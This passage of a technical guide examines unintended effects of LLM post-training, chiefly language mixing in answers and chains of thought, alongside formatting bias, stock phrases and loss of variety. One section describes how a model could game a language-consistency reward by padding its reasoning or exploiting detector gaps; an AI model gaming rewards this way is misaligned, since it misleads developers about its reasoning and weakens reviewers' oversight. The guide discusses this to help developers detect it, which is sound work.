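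Compressing a model's weights is a less likely cause, at least when the compression is moderate. Marchisio and colleagues tested Command R+ with its weights stored in 16, 8 and 4 bits, and saw harm only at 4 bits, where the line-level rate for Indonesian fell from 97% to 91%. The Indonesian drop didn't recur when they ran the 16-bit and 4-bit versions five times each. But on English prompts that asked for another language, the average fell from 91.0% to 90.1%, and the worst 16-bit run beat the best 4-bit one. The 4-bit weights therefore lowered the rate by about one point, on one model.

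### Arabic words in ChatGPT's answers

In April 2026, ChatGPT users in the United States posted screenshots of Arabic words in English conversations. The New York Post reported this on 12 April, and the Syrian state news agency SANA covered it the next day in *مستخدمون يرصدون إدراج كلمات عربية في محادثات إنكليزية عبر ChatGPT*. The Russian news site Подмосковье сегодня relayed a similar Daily Mail report in *Восстание машин*. It wrote that Armenian, Hebrew, Spanish, Chinese and Russian had also appeared, and that some answers had the wrong digits.

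The screenshots are reasonable evidence that the switches happened, but the causes given in the press are guesses. According to the Russian article, the model sometimes picks a more "convenient" token because it is probable and needs less computation. SANA presents a similar idea only as a possibility. *Alerta por fallos recurrentes en ChatGPT*, in Uruguay's El País, calls the switches a programming fault and reports that ChatGPT, when asked, replied that the words had slipped in by mistake. That reply is not evidence of the cause, because a model has no record of why it produced a word.

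Saving computation is a weak explanation for language switching. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so producing an Arabic token takes no less computation than producing an English one. A word that fits into fewer tokens does save steps later, but an ordinary sampler picks one token at a time, regardless of how many will follow.

A Reddit user noticed that the Arabic word in a recipe meant "low", and suggested that it was part of "low-fat yogurt". A word with the right meaning in the wrong language would make sense if the Arabic and English words were both likely candidates for the same place, as in the "quick brown fox" example. The Thai greeting in Claude's answers, by contrast, was unrelated to the surrounding text. But the Arabic word is a single example, and a serving fault that only slightly disturbed the probabilities could also promote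 a near-synonym. Without access to the model, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether preference tuning, another stage of training or the serving software was responsible.

### Order of diagnosis

A developer with access can narrow down the cause in four steps. If the switches began suddenly and the model hadn't changed, the third step should come first.

The cause of a language switch can be narrowed down by giving the model the prompt together with its own answer up to the foreign word, then reading off the probabilities for the next token. Rerunning the whole prompt at temperature zero is a poor test on its own, because the new answer may diverge before it reaches the sentence where the switch occurred. If the foreign word is one of several plausible candidates, a lower temperature or a lower top-p will make it rarer. If it is the top candidate, the cause lies in training or in the serving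 software. If it has almost no probability when recalculated in simple, unoptimized software, the fault is probably in the production system.

Comparing the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of a model on the same prompts and settings, separately for each language, can show where language switching increases. The base model needs a few worked examples in its prompt, or the test may mostly measure its failure to answer. A jump in whole answers in the wrong language after SFT suggests a shortage of training data in the affected languages, and adding a modest amount is the first thing to try. A jump in stray words in the wrong language after preference tuning matches what happened to Command R and OLMo. Adding other languages to the preference data may help, but it didn't bring Command R back to its SFT level. SASFT is an option at the SFT stage, though its published tests don't show whether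 the benefit survives later preference tuning.

If none of the checkpoints switches languages in the test software but users still see foreign words, the next step is to run the production system on the same prompts. Changing the hardware, numerical precision and batch size one at a time can help show which of them causes the switching. Each prompt needs many runs because faults like the one in the token-ranking routine are intermittent. It also helps to compare the dates of the first complaints with the deployment log. If the model is also available through another company's platform, even a customer can quickly check whether it switches languages there too.

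Developers can check the preference data by counting the pairs in each language, then finding those in which only one answer switches language and measuring how often labelers preferred that answer. Labelers who read both languages may not mind a stray English word, and some may not notice it. If they chose answers that switched language as often as those that didn't, their choices gave the reward model no training signal against switching.

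Votes from users need a separate check because they can influence both what a model learns and whether the company releases it. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that an update in April 2025 added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also looks at these votes when it tests a new model on a small number of users.

A reward model trained on single votes, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, can learn to score one language lower than another. A comparison between two Finnish answers to the same question can't teach it that Finnish is worse than English, because both answers are in Finnish. Suppose Finnish answers get a thumbs-up 60% of the time and English ones 80%, because the model's Finnish is clumsy or Finnish users are stricter. A reward model fitted to those votes may score any Finnish text lower, and a policy trained on it could get a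 higher reward by answering a Finnish question in English. Developers can compare the share of positive votes by language in a few minutes. If the shares differ, they can measure each vote against the average for its own language, which removes the incentive to switch.

Developers can also train against language switching directly, using preference pairs in which the preferred answer has no switch and the rejected answer is the same text with a switch added. The trained model needs testing on more than one kind of prompt, because DPO on similar pairs helped OLMo with simple mixed-language prompts but not with all the complex ones.

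## Language mixing in the chain of thought

Language mixing in reasoning models most often involves Chinese and English. The evidence suggests that RLVR is a more likely cause than RLHF, although people tend to blame RLHF for this too. Models trained with only SFT and RLHF mix languages little, and the heaviest known mixing is in a model trained with RLVR. However, the evidence that RLVR causes mixing is incomplete, as is the evidence for the popular claim that mixing improves a model's reasoning.

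### DeepSeek-R1 and the language consistency reward

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with RLVR straight after pretraining, without SFT. They used GRPO on maths, coding and logic problems and rewarded correct answers in the right format. The reward did not depend on how readable the reasoning was. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

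The researchers attribute the mixing to the base model, whose pretraining data were mostly in those two languages. This explains which languages the model mixed, but not why it didn't stay in the language of the question.

The KL penalty could do little to preserve the model's original language use. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy. Any mixing the model had picked up by then became part of the new reference, so the penalty no longer discouraged it.

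For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, they began with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They then added a language consistency reward to the reinforcement learning, calculated over the chain of thought:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A 2,000-word chain of thought with 100 words in the wrong language scores 0.95, the fraction of its words in the right language. The researchers added this score to the rest of the reward.

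As with a length penalty, GRPO's standardization makes the strength of this reward depend on the problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point and half of the answers in a group are correct, a chain that is two percentage points less consistent has an advantage only about 0.04 lower. If every answer is correct, the same two points can determine which answers the update reinforces. The pressure to stay in one language is therefore strongest on problems the model always or never solves and weakest on those it is still learning, which may help limit the loss of accuracy.

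Guo and colleagues report that the language consistency reward led to a "slight degradation" in performance. They kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

The published scores for each stage don't isolate the accuracy lost by keeping to one language, because several stages of training separate R1-Zero from the finished R1. Accuracy on AIME fell from 77.9% for R1-Zero to 59.0% after the first round of SFT, which the researchers attribute to the small size of that dataset, and recovered to 74.0% after reinforcement learning with the consistency reward. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, but it scored below R1-Zero on a Chinese maths olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (71.5% against 75.8%).

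The DeepSeek-R1 paper warns that R1 may still reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

### Mixing at different stages of training

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tried to find the stage at which mixing begins. They gave ten models the 500 problems in the maths benchmark MATH500, in both Chinese and English, and always selected the most probable next token. A program counted the switches between Chinese and English, ignoring formulas, variable names and functions such as "sin". The table shows the results for Chinese prompts.

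| Model | Main training after pretraining | Answers with a switch | Switches per answer | Tokens per switch | Tokens in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 668 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 1,987 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 217 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 586 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT, RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 3,575 | 0.08% |
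| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 7,049 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RLVR with consistency reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 688 | 0.38% |

The researchers also tested DeepSeek's base model but set its result aside because its output rambled and often failed to stop. English prompts produced almost no mixing. Even QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on only three of 500 English problems (0.6%). The mixing in these models is therefore mostly English inside Chinese reasoning.

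Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR triggers language mixing, while SFT and RLHF suppress it. They argue that this happens because SFT examples are mostly in one language and human raters prefer answers in one language, whereas RLVR rewards only the result.

The fall from 14.8% to 8.8% is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks, because the Instruct model wrote less. Its answers averaged 672 tokens in a test capped at 4,096, while the base model's averaged 1,041, so both models produced 13 or 14 mixed answers per 100,000 tokens. The other columns are better evidence of suppression. Switches fell from 1.98 to 0.36 per answer, and the share of English tokens fell by more than 80%, so the Instruct model left Chinese about as often per token but returned to it sooner and switched fewer times. The comparison can't separate the effects of RLHF and SFT, since the Instruct model had both.

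Length also affects the comparison with RLVR models. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote chains of thought two to three times as long as the Qwen base model's, but switched languages about as often per token. English also made up a smaller share of their text. Only QwQ-32B-Preview clearly mixed languages more than the base model.

The two models switched languages three to five times as often per token as the chat models in their own families. RLVR may therefore let language switching from pretraining return, rather than create it, because the reward no longer favors text in one language.

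RLHF can discourage language mixing only in text that the reward model scores. When a chat model such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct works through a problem, its reasoning is part of the answer, so a reward model can score it. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues scored safety on the whole response but helpfulness only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Adding ordinary RLHF to a reasoning model may therefore leave language mixing in its chain of thought unchanged.

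#### The disagreement over R1-Zero

Li and colleagues found language switches in 27.1% of R1's answers but only 10.9% of R1-Zero's, even though DeepSeek had added a reward for language consistency to R1's training to reduce the mixing it saw in R1-Zero. R1-Zero should be the clearest test of RLVR because it had neither SFT nor that reward.

They suggest that always taking the most probable token may explain the discrepancy. DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1 during training, and in the tests on Command R, stray words became much more common near that temperature. But QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages heavily without any random sampling, so temperature can't fully explain the mixing in every model.

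The prompts may also matter. Guo and colleagues saw mixing particularly when the training prompts involved several languages, whereas each MATH500 problem was in one. The choice of measure matters too. R1-Zero switched languages far less often than R1 but wrote about twice as large a share of its tokens in English, so it must have stayed in English longer each time. DeepSeek released both models, so researchers with enough hardware could settle most of these questions by running them on the same prompts at a temperature of 1.

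Li and colleagues call their claim about RLVR preliminary because they had no models that differed only in RLVR training. A controlled test would train the same checkpoint with and without RLVR and compare the number of language switches per 1,000 tokens.

#### What the switches look like

Most of the switches in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers were short English phrases inside Chinese sentences. In one, the model wrote that division becomes "undefined", using the English word, which takes one token. Each of the two Chinese alternatives takes two tokens and has a second meaning that could confuse the reader. Other switches introduced technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity".

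Some switches were set phrases, such as "wait a minute" before the model checked a step or the heading "Final Answer" above a Chinese result. The researchers think these may come from the fine-tuning data. An answer entirely in Chinese except for that heading would still count as mixed, so the 77.4% probably includes some trivial cases, although an average of seven switches per answer means that many were not trivial. An audit should count set phrases separately, because removing them from the SFT data may be enough to eliminate them.

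Finally, the model sometimes moved into English altogether when it was stuck. It often failed to solve the problem anyway.

Harder problems had longer chains, and longer chains had slightly more switches per token. Li and colleagues interpret the switching as a strategy for difficult problems. A simpler explanation may be that one switch makes the next more likely, as it seemed to in Command R's answers, so the rate rises as the chain goes on.

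### How reinforcement learning could favor mixing

To see how mixing might grow, Li and colleagues examined successive checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had trained it with GRPO, starting from a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. At each checkpoint, Li and colleagues compared the scores of mixed-language and single-language answers to MATH500 problems posed in English.

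| Training step | Answers that mixed languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

At step 0 the overall average score was 0.320, so mixed answers averaged 0.118 above it and the others 0.039 below. A GRPO update based on those scores makes the mixed answers more probable. It also reinforces the mixing, whether or not that helped solve the problem, because GRPO reinforces every token of a better-than-average answer. Once all the answers mix languages, GRPO can no longer compare them with unmixed ones, and nothing in the reward brings unmixed answers back.

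The mechanism is plausible, but little data supports it. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 64, so each row probably rests on 64 answers. By step 1,200, only nine answers were in one language, and those scored higher than the mixed ones. This contradicts the paper's claim that mixed answers "consistently" did better.

Before this training began, the small model already mixed languages in a quarter of its answers to English problems, which is also odd because the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on R1's outputs never switched on English prompts. The difference could be due to the model's size, the sampling settings or the detector. Reading a few of the answers would show which, and until somebody does, the rise to 100% is weak evidence about larger models.

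#### Selecting a language without rewarding it

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, showed in an artificial setting that reinforcement learning can change the language of reasoning even though language is not part of the reward. They used easy multiple-choice science questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The labels were unrelated to the questions.

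In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to behave in two ways, each about half of the time. As "Alice", it answered A questions correctly and refused B questions. As "Bob", it did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning only to A questions, rewarding correct answers. After this training, the model behaved as Alice on every question. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same.

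A variant replaced the names with languages. The model could either reason in English, answer A questions and refuse B questions, or reason in Chinese, refuse A questions and answer B questions. When the researchers rewarded correct answers on B questions, the model came to reason in Chinese on all of them. It usually reasoned in Chinese on A questions too, so it usually refused them.

The experiment shows that developers can't rule out an effect on language just because the reward ignores it. The researchers had deliberately tied language to correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that such an effect occurs in ordinary training. But if a model happens to solve a class of problems more often in English, training on correctness alone should push it towards English.

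Barzdukas and colleagues also derive a result for the case in which two ways of answering are equally good. They treat the model as choosing among fixed behaviors, where behavior $i$ has probability $w_i$ and average reward $r_i$. Training then changes the logit $\eta_i$, the number that sets this probability, at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward over all behaviors. Suppose a model mixes languages in 50% of its answers, reasons only in Chinese in 20%, and gives up in the remaining 30%. Both kinds of reasoning always succeed and earn 1, and giving up earns 0, so $\bar R$ is 0.7. The logit for mixing rises at a rate of 0.15 and the one for Chinese at 0.06. Mixing pulls further ahead even though it is no more accurate.

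This is only a sketch, because a real language model's behaviors change during training. In the sketch, whichever behavior is rarer at first is at a disadvantage. Mixing started at 25% in the checkpoints above and still took over, so if the sketch applies, mixed answers must have had some real advantage in reward.

### Does mixing improve reasoning?

Li and colleagues tested the effect of mixing by blocking it. While QwQ-32B-Preview answered the Chinese problems of MATH500, they masked English tokens by setting their probability to zero. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91% to 85%. A paired test gave p = 0.0017, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

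The same intervention helped on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank maths problems from China's college entrance exam. The model did better on these problems when it could write only Chinese.

The two results make sense if the model has a stronger language for each kind of problem. Without masking, it solved 92.6% of the MATH500 problems in English and 90.6% in Chinese, but 84.3% of the Gaokao problems in English and 87.7% in Chinese. Switching into English would then help on MATH500 and hurt on the Gaokao problems. The gain on MATH500 would come from using English, so a model that reasoned entirely in English might get all of it.

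#### Whether masking is a fair test

Masking a second language also disrupts how the model generates text. The model has learned to continue its own mixed text, and the mask repeatedly forces it to use tokens it had given a lower probability, in a chain that may run to thousands of tokens. Some of the blocked words, such as "wait", may be how the model starts to check its work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this disruption could explain a drop in accuracy.

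The improvement on the Gaokao problems shows that masking isn't always harmful, but it doesn't show how much harm the masking itself did on MATH500. Measuring that requires a control that disrupts the model equally without changing the language. Researchers could block the model's preferred Chinese word at as many positions as the mask affected, so that it has to use the next best Chinese word. If accuracy also fell by five points, the change of language would not explain the original drop.

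Training a model to use one language is a fairer test of the value of mixing, because the model can learn to express each step in that language. DeepSeek compared training with and without the consistency reward and found that the reward lowered performance only slightly. Even that loss may overstate the value of mixing, since adding a second goal to training can itself lower performance on the first.

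Xie and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller model and concluded that mixing languages harms reasoning. Li and colleagues object that this conclusion rests on a single dataset of logic puzzles, but their own tests all use maths problems, and their interventions use one model.

#### Choosing when to switch

If some language switches help and others hurt, a program that could tell them apart should raise accuracy. To build one, Li and colleagues took points where the model switched languages, or where both languages were likely, and generated the rest of the answer with and without the switch. They labeled a switch "beneficial" if only the version with the switch reached the right answer, and "harmful" if only the version without it did.

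Most language switches made no difference. In the MATH500 test problems, 79% of switches were neutral, 11% were beneficial and 10% were harmful. In the Gaokao problems, 71% were neutral, 16% were beneficial and 13% were harmful.

We would expect nearly equal numbers of beneficial and harmful switches if many of the labels were due to chance. Changing any word in a long chain of thought can change the reasoning that follows, and sometimes the answer. Replacing one Chinese word with another at the same points would show how often this happens without a language switch.

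The researchers trained a probe, a small network, to predict the label from the model's internal state. During generation, the probe blocked switches it classified as harmful and forced ones it classified as beneficial. Across five random divisions into training and test problems, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on the Gaokao problems (standard deviation 2.12).

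These gains amount to very few extra problems solved. Each test set held a fifth of the problems, which is 100 for MATH500 and about 24 for Gaokao, so a gain of 2.92 points on Gaokao is less than one extra problem.

The probe's scores also give reason to doubt that it caused the rise in accuracy on the Gaokao problems. The researchers scored it +1 for handling a beneficial or harmful switch correctly and −1 for getting one wrong. Its average on the Gaokao problems was 0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040, which is no better than leaving the model alone. Its average on MATH500 was 0.0056, about twice its standard deviation, so the gain there is more believable.

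Li and colleagues call mixing a deliberate strategy, but their results better support the narrower claim that suddenly blocking English in a model that normally uses it can lower its accuracy.

### Mixing in other languages

For *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected 7,000 chains of thought from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages. The models reasoned mainly in English for most non-English prompts, but often reasoned mainly in Chinese when the prompt was in Arabic, Hindi or Thai. Those three languages aren't related to Chinese and use different scripts, so the models weren't switching to a similar language. Models often quoted part of the prompt in its original language and then reasoned about it in another, or translated it first.

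They then used a statistical model to relate mixing to correct answers, allowing for differences between models, languages and questions. One of their measures, the integration index, is the share of neighboring tokens that are in different languages:

$$I = \frac{\text{number of switches}}{n-1}$$

for a chain of $n$ tokens. Another measures how evenly the chain is divided between languages. The two can differ widely. If a chain has 500 tokens of Thai followed by 500 of English, the division is perfectly even but there is only one switch, so $I$ is 0.001. If the chain is in Thai with 50 separate English words scattered through it, the division is very uneven, but there are about 100 switches and $I$ is 0.1.

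In the first 7,000 chains, the density of language switching was not significantly related to accuracy. Answers were more often correct when the words after a switch had the right meaning, and more often wrong when the switching was fluent. The fluency result calls for caution because a language model rated the fluency, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.45 with those in an existing dataset.

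In more than 80,000 chains of thought from a later stage of the project, frequent switching between languages correlated with wrong answers. Correct answers correlated with reasoning mainly in English, a more even division between languages, and accurate word choice. This fits the idea that a model benefits from doing substantial parts of its reasoning in its stronger language. Scattering English words through a sentence doesn't seem to have the same benefit.

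These are associations, so they can't show that dense switching causes errors. A model may switch more because it is already struggling with the problem, as QwQ-32B-Preview seemed to do.

The later chains came from three models that Lin and Jurgens fine-tuned on six kinds of task in seven languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba, with about a million tokens for each task and language. Fine-tuning on translation most consistently moved the models' mixing towards the patterns associated with correct answers, particularly in languages with little training data. The translation examples did not have to demonstrate mixed reasoning. SFT can therefore change both how and how often a model mixes languages, even with a modest amount of data.

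### Ways to reduce mixing

Filtering the SFT data is the easiest remedy to add. For the second round of SFT on DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues generated reasoning with an earlier version of the model, then kept the correct answers and discarded chains that mixed languages, which left about 600,000 examples. They evidently didn't rely on the filter alone, since they kept the consistency reward in the reinforcement learning that followed. RLVR can bring the mixing back if the reward no longer discourages it.

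Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, applied a language-mixing penalty in the RLHF stage instead. They trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model that normally scored only the final answer. They added a separate rule to cover the reasoning as well. If the prompt is entirely in English and either the chain of thought or the answer contains a non-English token, the reward becomes the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

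The reward model's scores have no fixed range, so a constant penalty could be too small in one batch and too large in another. Tying the penalty to the lowest score guarantees that a mixed-language answer ranks last.

The rule also affects the other answers in the group. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and used GRPO. Suppose one answer mixes languages, the other seven have evenly spaced scores from −3 to 3, and the lowest score in the batch is −5. The mixed answer gets −15, which gives it an advantage of about −2.5. The best of the other seven gets an advantage of +0.9 and the worst −0.2, compared with +1.5 and −1.5 if the mixed answer were left out. For this prompt, the model learns mostly to avoid the foreign token and much less about which of the other answers was best.

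A larger penalty would hardly change the mixed answer's advantage, which can't fall below about −2.65 for a single outlier among eight. It would only bring the other answers' advantages closer together. If all eight answers mix languages, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the penalty.

The rule also penalizes every foreign word. A response to an English request for a Spanish lesson or a translation into French would get the lowest reward for doing what the user asked. A team that copies the rule should leave out such prompts or exempt them. The rule also doesn't cover prompts in other languages, where Li and colleagues found nearly all of the mixing.

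After RLHF with this penalty, scores on AIME 2024 rose by 1.5 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and coding scores rose by about 9 to 11. The penalty didn't prevent a general improvement, although the scores don't show what would have happened without it. A penalty on English prompts should hurt performance little, since models rarely switch languages on them.

#### How a model could satisfy a language reward and still mix

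A model can hack a language reward. DeepSeek's version measures the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so a model can raise its score by writing more in that language without removing any foreign words. If the target language is Chinese, a 1,000-word chain with 50 English words scores 0.95. Adding another 1,000 words of Chinese raises the score to 0.975. This gives the model a small incentive to pad its reasoning, on top of any that the training objective already creates.

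A detector that labels a whole chain by its main language is even easier to satisfy, because nearly half of the text could be in another language without changing the label. Exceptions for legitimate foreign text also leave gaps. If the detector removes formulas before counting, for example, it misses any English words inside them.

Developers also have to decide how to count Chinese words, which have no spaces between them. Using different detectors for training and evaluation is a sensible precaution. If the training reward rises but the number of switches per 1,000 tokens measured by the second detector stays the same, the model has learned to score better on the first detector without switching languages less. Developers can usually see how it does this by reading a few dozen chains.

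### Readability against accuracy

How much accuracy a developer should give up for readable reasoning depends on who reads it. Users need to follow the chain of thought if a product shows it to them. Otherwise, the main readers are developers looking for the cause of a wrong answer and reviewers checking whether the model reasoned acceptably. A reviewer who reads only English can't judge a step written in Chinese.

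Translating the finished chain of thought is an alternative when people read only a small sample. Translation doesn't change the model's reasoning, so its accuracy stays the same. But a translation may hide ambiguities or mistakes that a reviewer needs to see, so the original should stay available.

The target language can differ from the user's. For example, a model could reason entirely in English and answer in Yoruba. That would suit English-speaking reviewers, and Lin and Jurgens found that reasoning mainly in English was associated with correct answers. It would not help a Yoruba speaker who wants to check the steps. But making a model reason in the user's language could reduce performance much more than the slight loss DeepSeek reported if the model is weak in that language. DeepSeek's model was strong in both Chinese and English.

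When people read the reasoning and the model is strong in the target language, a language-consistency reward looks like the better choice. According to the best available evidence, it reduces accuracy slightly. Masking tokens in a finished model is quicker to set up, but it is the riskiest way to enforce one language. It lowered the MATH500 score by more than five points, and the model had no chance to adapt to the restriction.

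A team can measure how much accuracy the language-consistency reward loses in its own model by training twice from the same checkpoint, with and without the reward. A small benchmark such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, isn't enough, because detecting a fall from 80% to 78% with 80% probability takes about 6,500 independent answers from each version. The team should also ask its reviewers to find planted errors in chains from both versions. If they find no more errors in the consistent chains than in the mixed ones, the reward has made the reasoning look better without making it easier to check.

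## Other unintended changes to check for

Tuning can also change a model's formatting, its stock phrases, the variety of its answers, how readily it agrees with users, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. These checks take little extra work once a team has collected answers for a length audit, because most can use the same prompts. Several of these changes also affect answer length or interfere with language detection.

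### Formatting

Human and model judges tend to reward lists and bold text, so tuned models use more of both. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of formatting from each answer, changed nothing else, and had models choose between the two versions. Across 200 pairs for each kind of formatting, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with emoji 86.8% and with a list 75.8%. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, 38.8% of winning answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of losing ones. But the winning answers were also 20% longer, so these votes alone don't show that people prefer lists for their own sake.

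Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to create such a bias. They removed every pair containing the formatting from a preference dataset, added a few pairs in which the formatted version was preferred, and trained a reward model on the result. The table shows the share of test pairs in which the model chose the formatted version.

| Biased pairs added | Chose bold | Chose list |
|---|---|---|
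| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 of them. The effect is probably this strong because the remaining data contained no formatted answers that lost. In ordinary data, where lists sometimes lose, 100 biased pairs should matter less.

Preference tuning then made the bias stronger. Iterative DPO and PPO, which keep sampling new answers from the model as it changes, added more formatting than a single round of DPO with the same number of queries to the reward model. Removing formatted pairs from the reward model's data didn't prevent the increase. Llama 3 8B Instruct still used more lists and bold text after DPO with the "None" reward models than it did before.

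The two-headed reward model from *ODIN* also works for formatting, with a count of bold words or list items in place of length. Bold text is rare, so many training batches have almost none and the correlation is unstable. Grouping the pairs by whether they contain the formatting, and skipping the correlation term where none do, mostly fixed this. The reward model's preference for bold fell from 89.0% to 54.5%, and its accuracy on chat comparisons hardly changed (98.3% to 98.0%). Without the grouping, chat accuracy fell to 84.2%. Deleting all formatted pairs instead removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by about 4 to 8 points in every category.

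Formatting in the policy can be measured as the share of its answers that contain a list, a heading or bold text, on prompts that a person would answer in prose.

### Stock phrases

The best-documented case of an overused word comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT‑5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. When use of these words rose again with GPT‑5.4, OpenAI found that two thirds of the mentions of "goblin" were in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

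The system prompt for that personality asked for playful language, so this concentration alone doesn't show that training caused it. The reward data are better evidence. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the versions with those words higher in 76.2% of datasets. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI reports no training run that removed only this reward, so the size of its contribution is unknown. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from human judgements, so this may not be RLHF in the strict sense.

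GPT‑5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT‑5.4. OpenAI used model outputs as SFT examples, and the SFT data for GPT‑5.5 contained many mentions of them. OpenAI had by then removed the reward and begun filtering the data, but GPT‑5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

Repetition is hard to train away because the reward model scores one answer at a time. A phrase can improve each answer slightly and still be tiresome in every third one. The RLHF objective has a known optimum that shows how far this can go:

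$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a phrase appears in 5% of the SFT model's answers and adds 0.1 to the reward, so that an answer with the phrase wins 52.5% of otherwise equal comparisons. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of the phrase appearing grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the optimal policy uses it in 28% of answers. Training usually stops short of the optimum, but even a slight preference can make a phrase much more common.

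Overused phrases need to be checked for separately in each language. Futurism, summarizing a 2026 report in Wired, describes ChatGPT telling Chinese users 我会稳稳地接住你, "I will catch you steadily", so often that it became a meme. ChatGPT also repeats a slogan about slashing prices from the shopping platform Pinduoduo. Wired suggests that the people who rate training text may favor familiar phrases. The summary includes no counts, and this explanation is a guess. A language detector would not flag these answers, and a list of overused English words would miss them.

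A simple measure is the share of answers that contain each word or short phrase, before and after tuning. Longer answers are more likely to contain any given phrase, so the comparison should use answers cut to the same length. Testing 20,000 phrases at the 5% level would flag about 1,000 by chance, so a second set of prompts should confirm any finding. Someone also has to read the examples to tell tics from legitimate uses. OpenAI's search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

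### Loss of variety

A model tuned with RLHF may give nearly the same answer every time someone asks the same question. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did the first thorough study of this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, at a temperature of 1, from versions of Llama 7B tuned to summarize text or follow instructions. They measured variety in wording (distinct word sequences, adjusted for length), meaning (the average distance between numerical representations of the answers), and logic (how often answers contradict one another). RLHF models gave substantially less varied answers to the same prompt than supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models did. Across different prompts, the reduction was smaller and appeared only on some measures.

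Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B from its base model through three lines of training. The Think line began with SFT on reasoning from two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think SFT model and added SFT on broader data. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

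| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed the most variety in both lines that included it. DPO substantially reduced variety in the Instruct line but had little effect in the Think line, perhaps because little variety was left to remove. The two lines aren't independent, since Instruct started with the Think model's losses and then recovered about 40% of them, but the results still rule out preference tuning as the sole cause. Making the Think models answer without a chain of thought didn't restore the variety.

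On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it was telling similar stories in different words. Counting distinct words would have missed this. Checking next-token probabilities can't replace sampling whole answers either, because *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect next-token diversity and whole-answer diversity differently.

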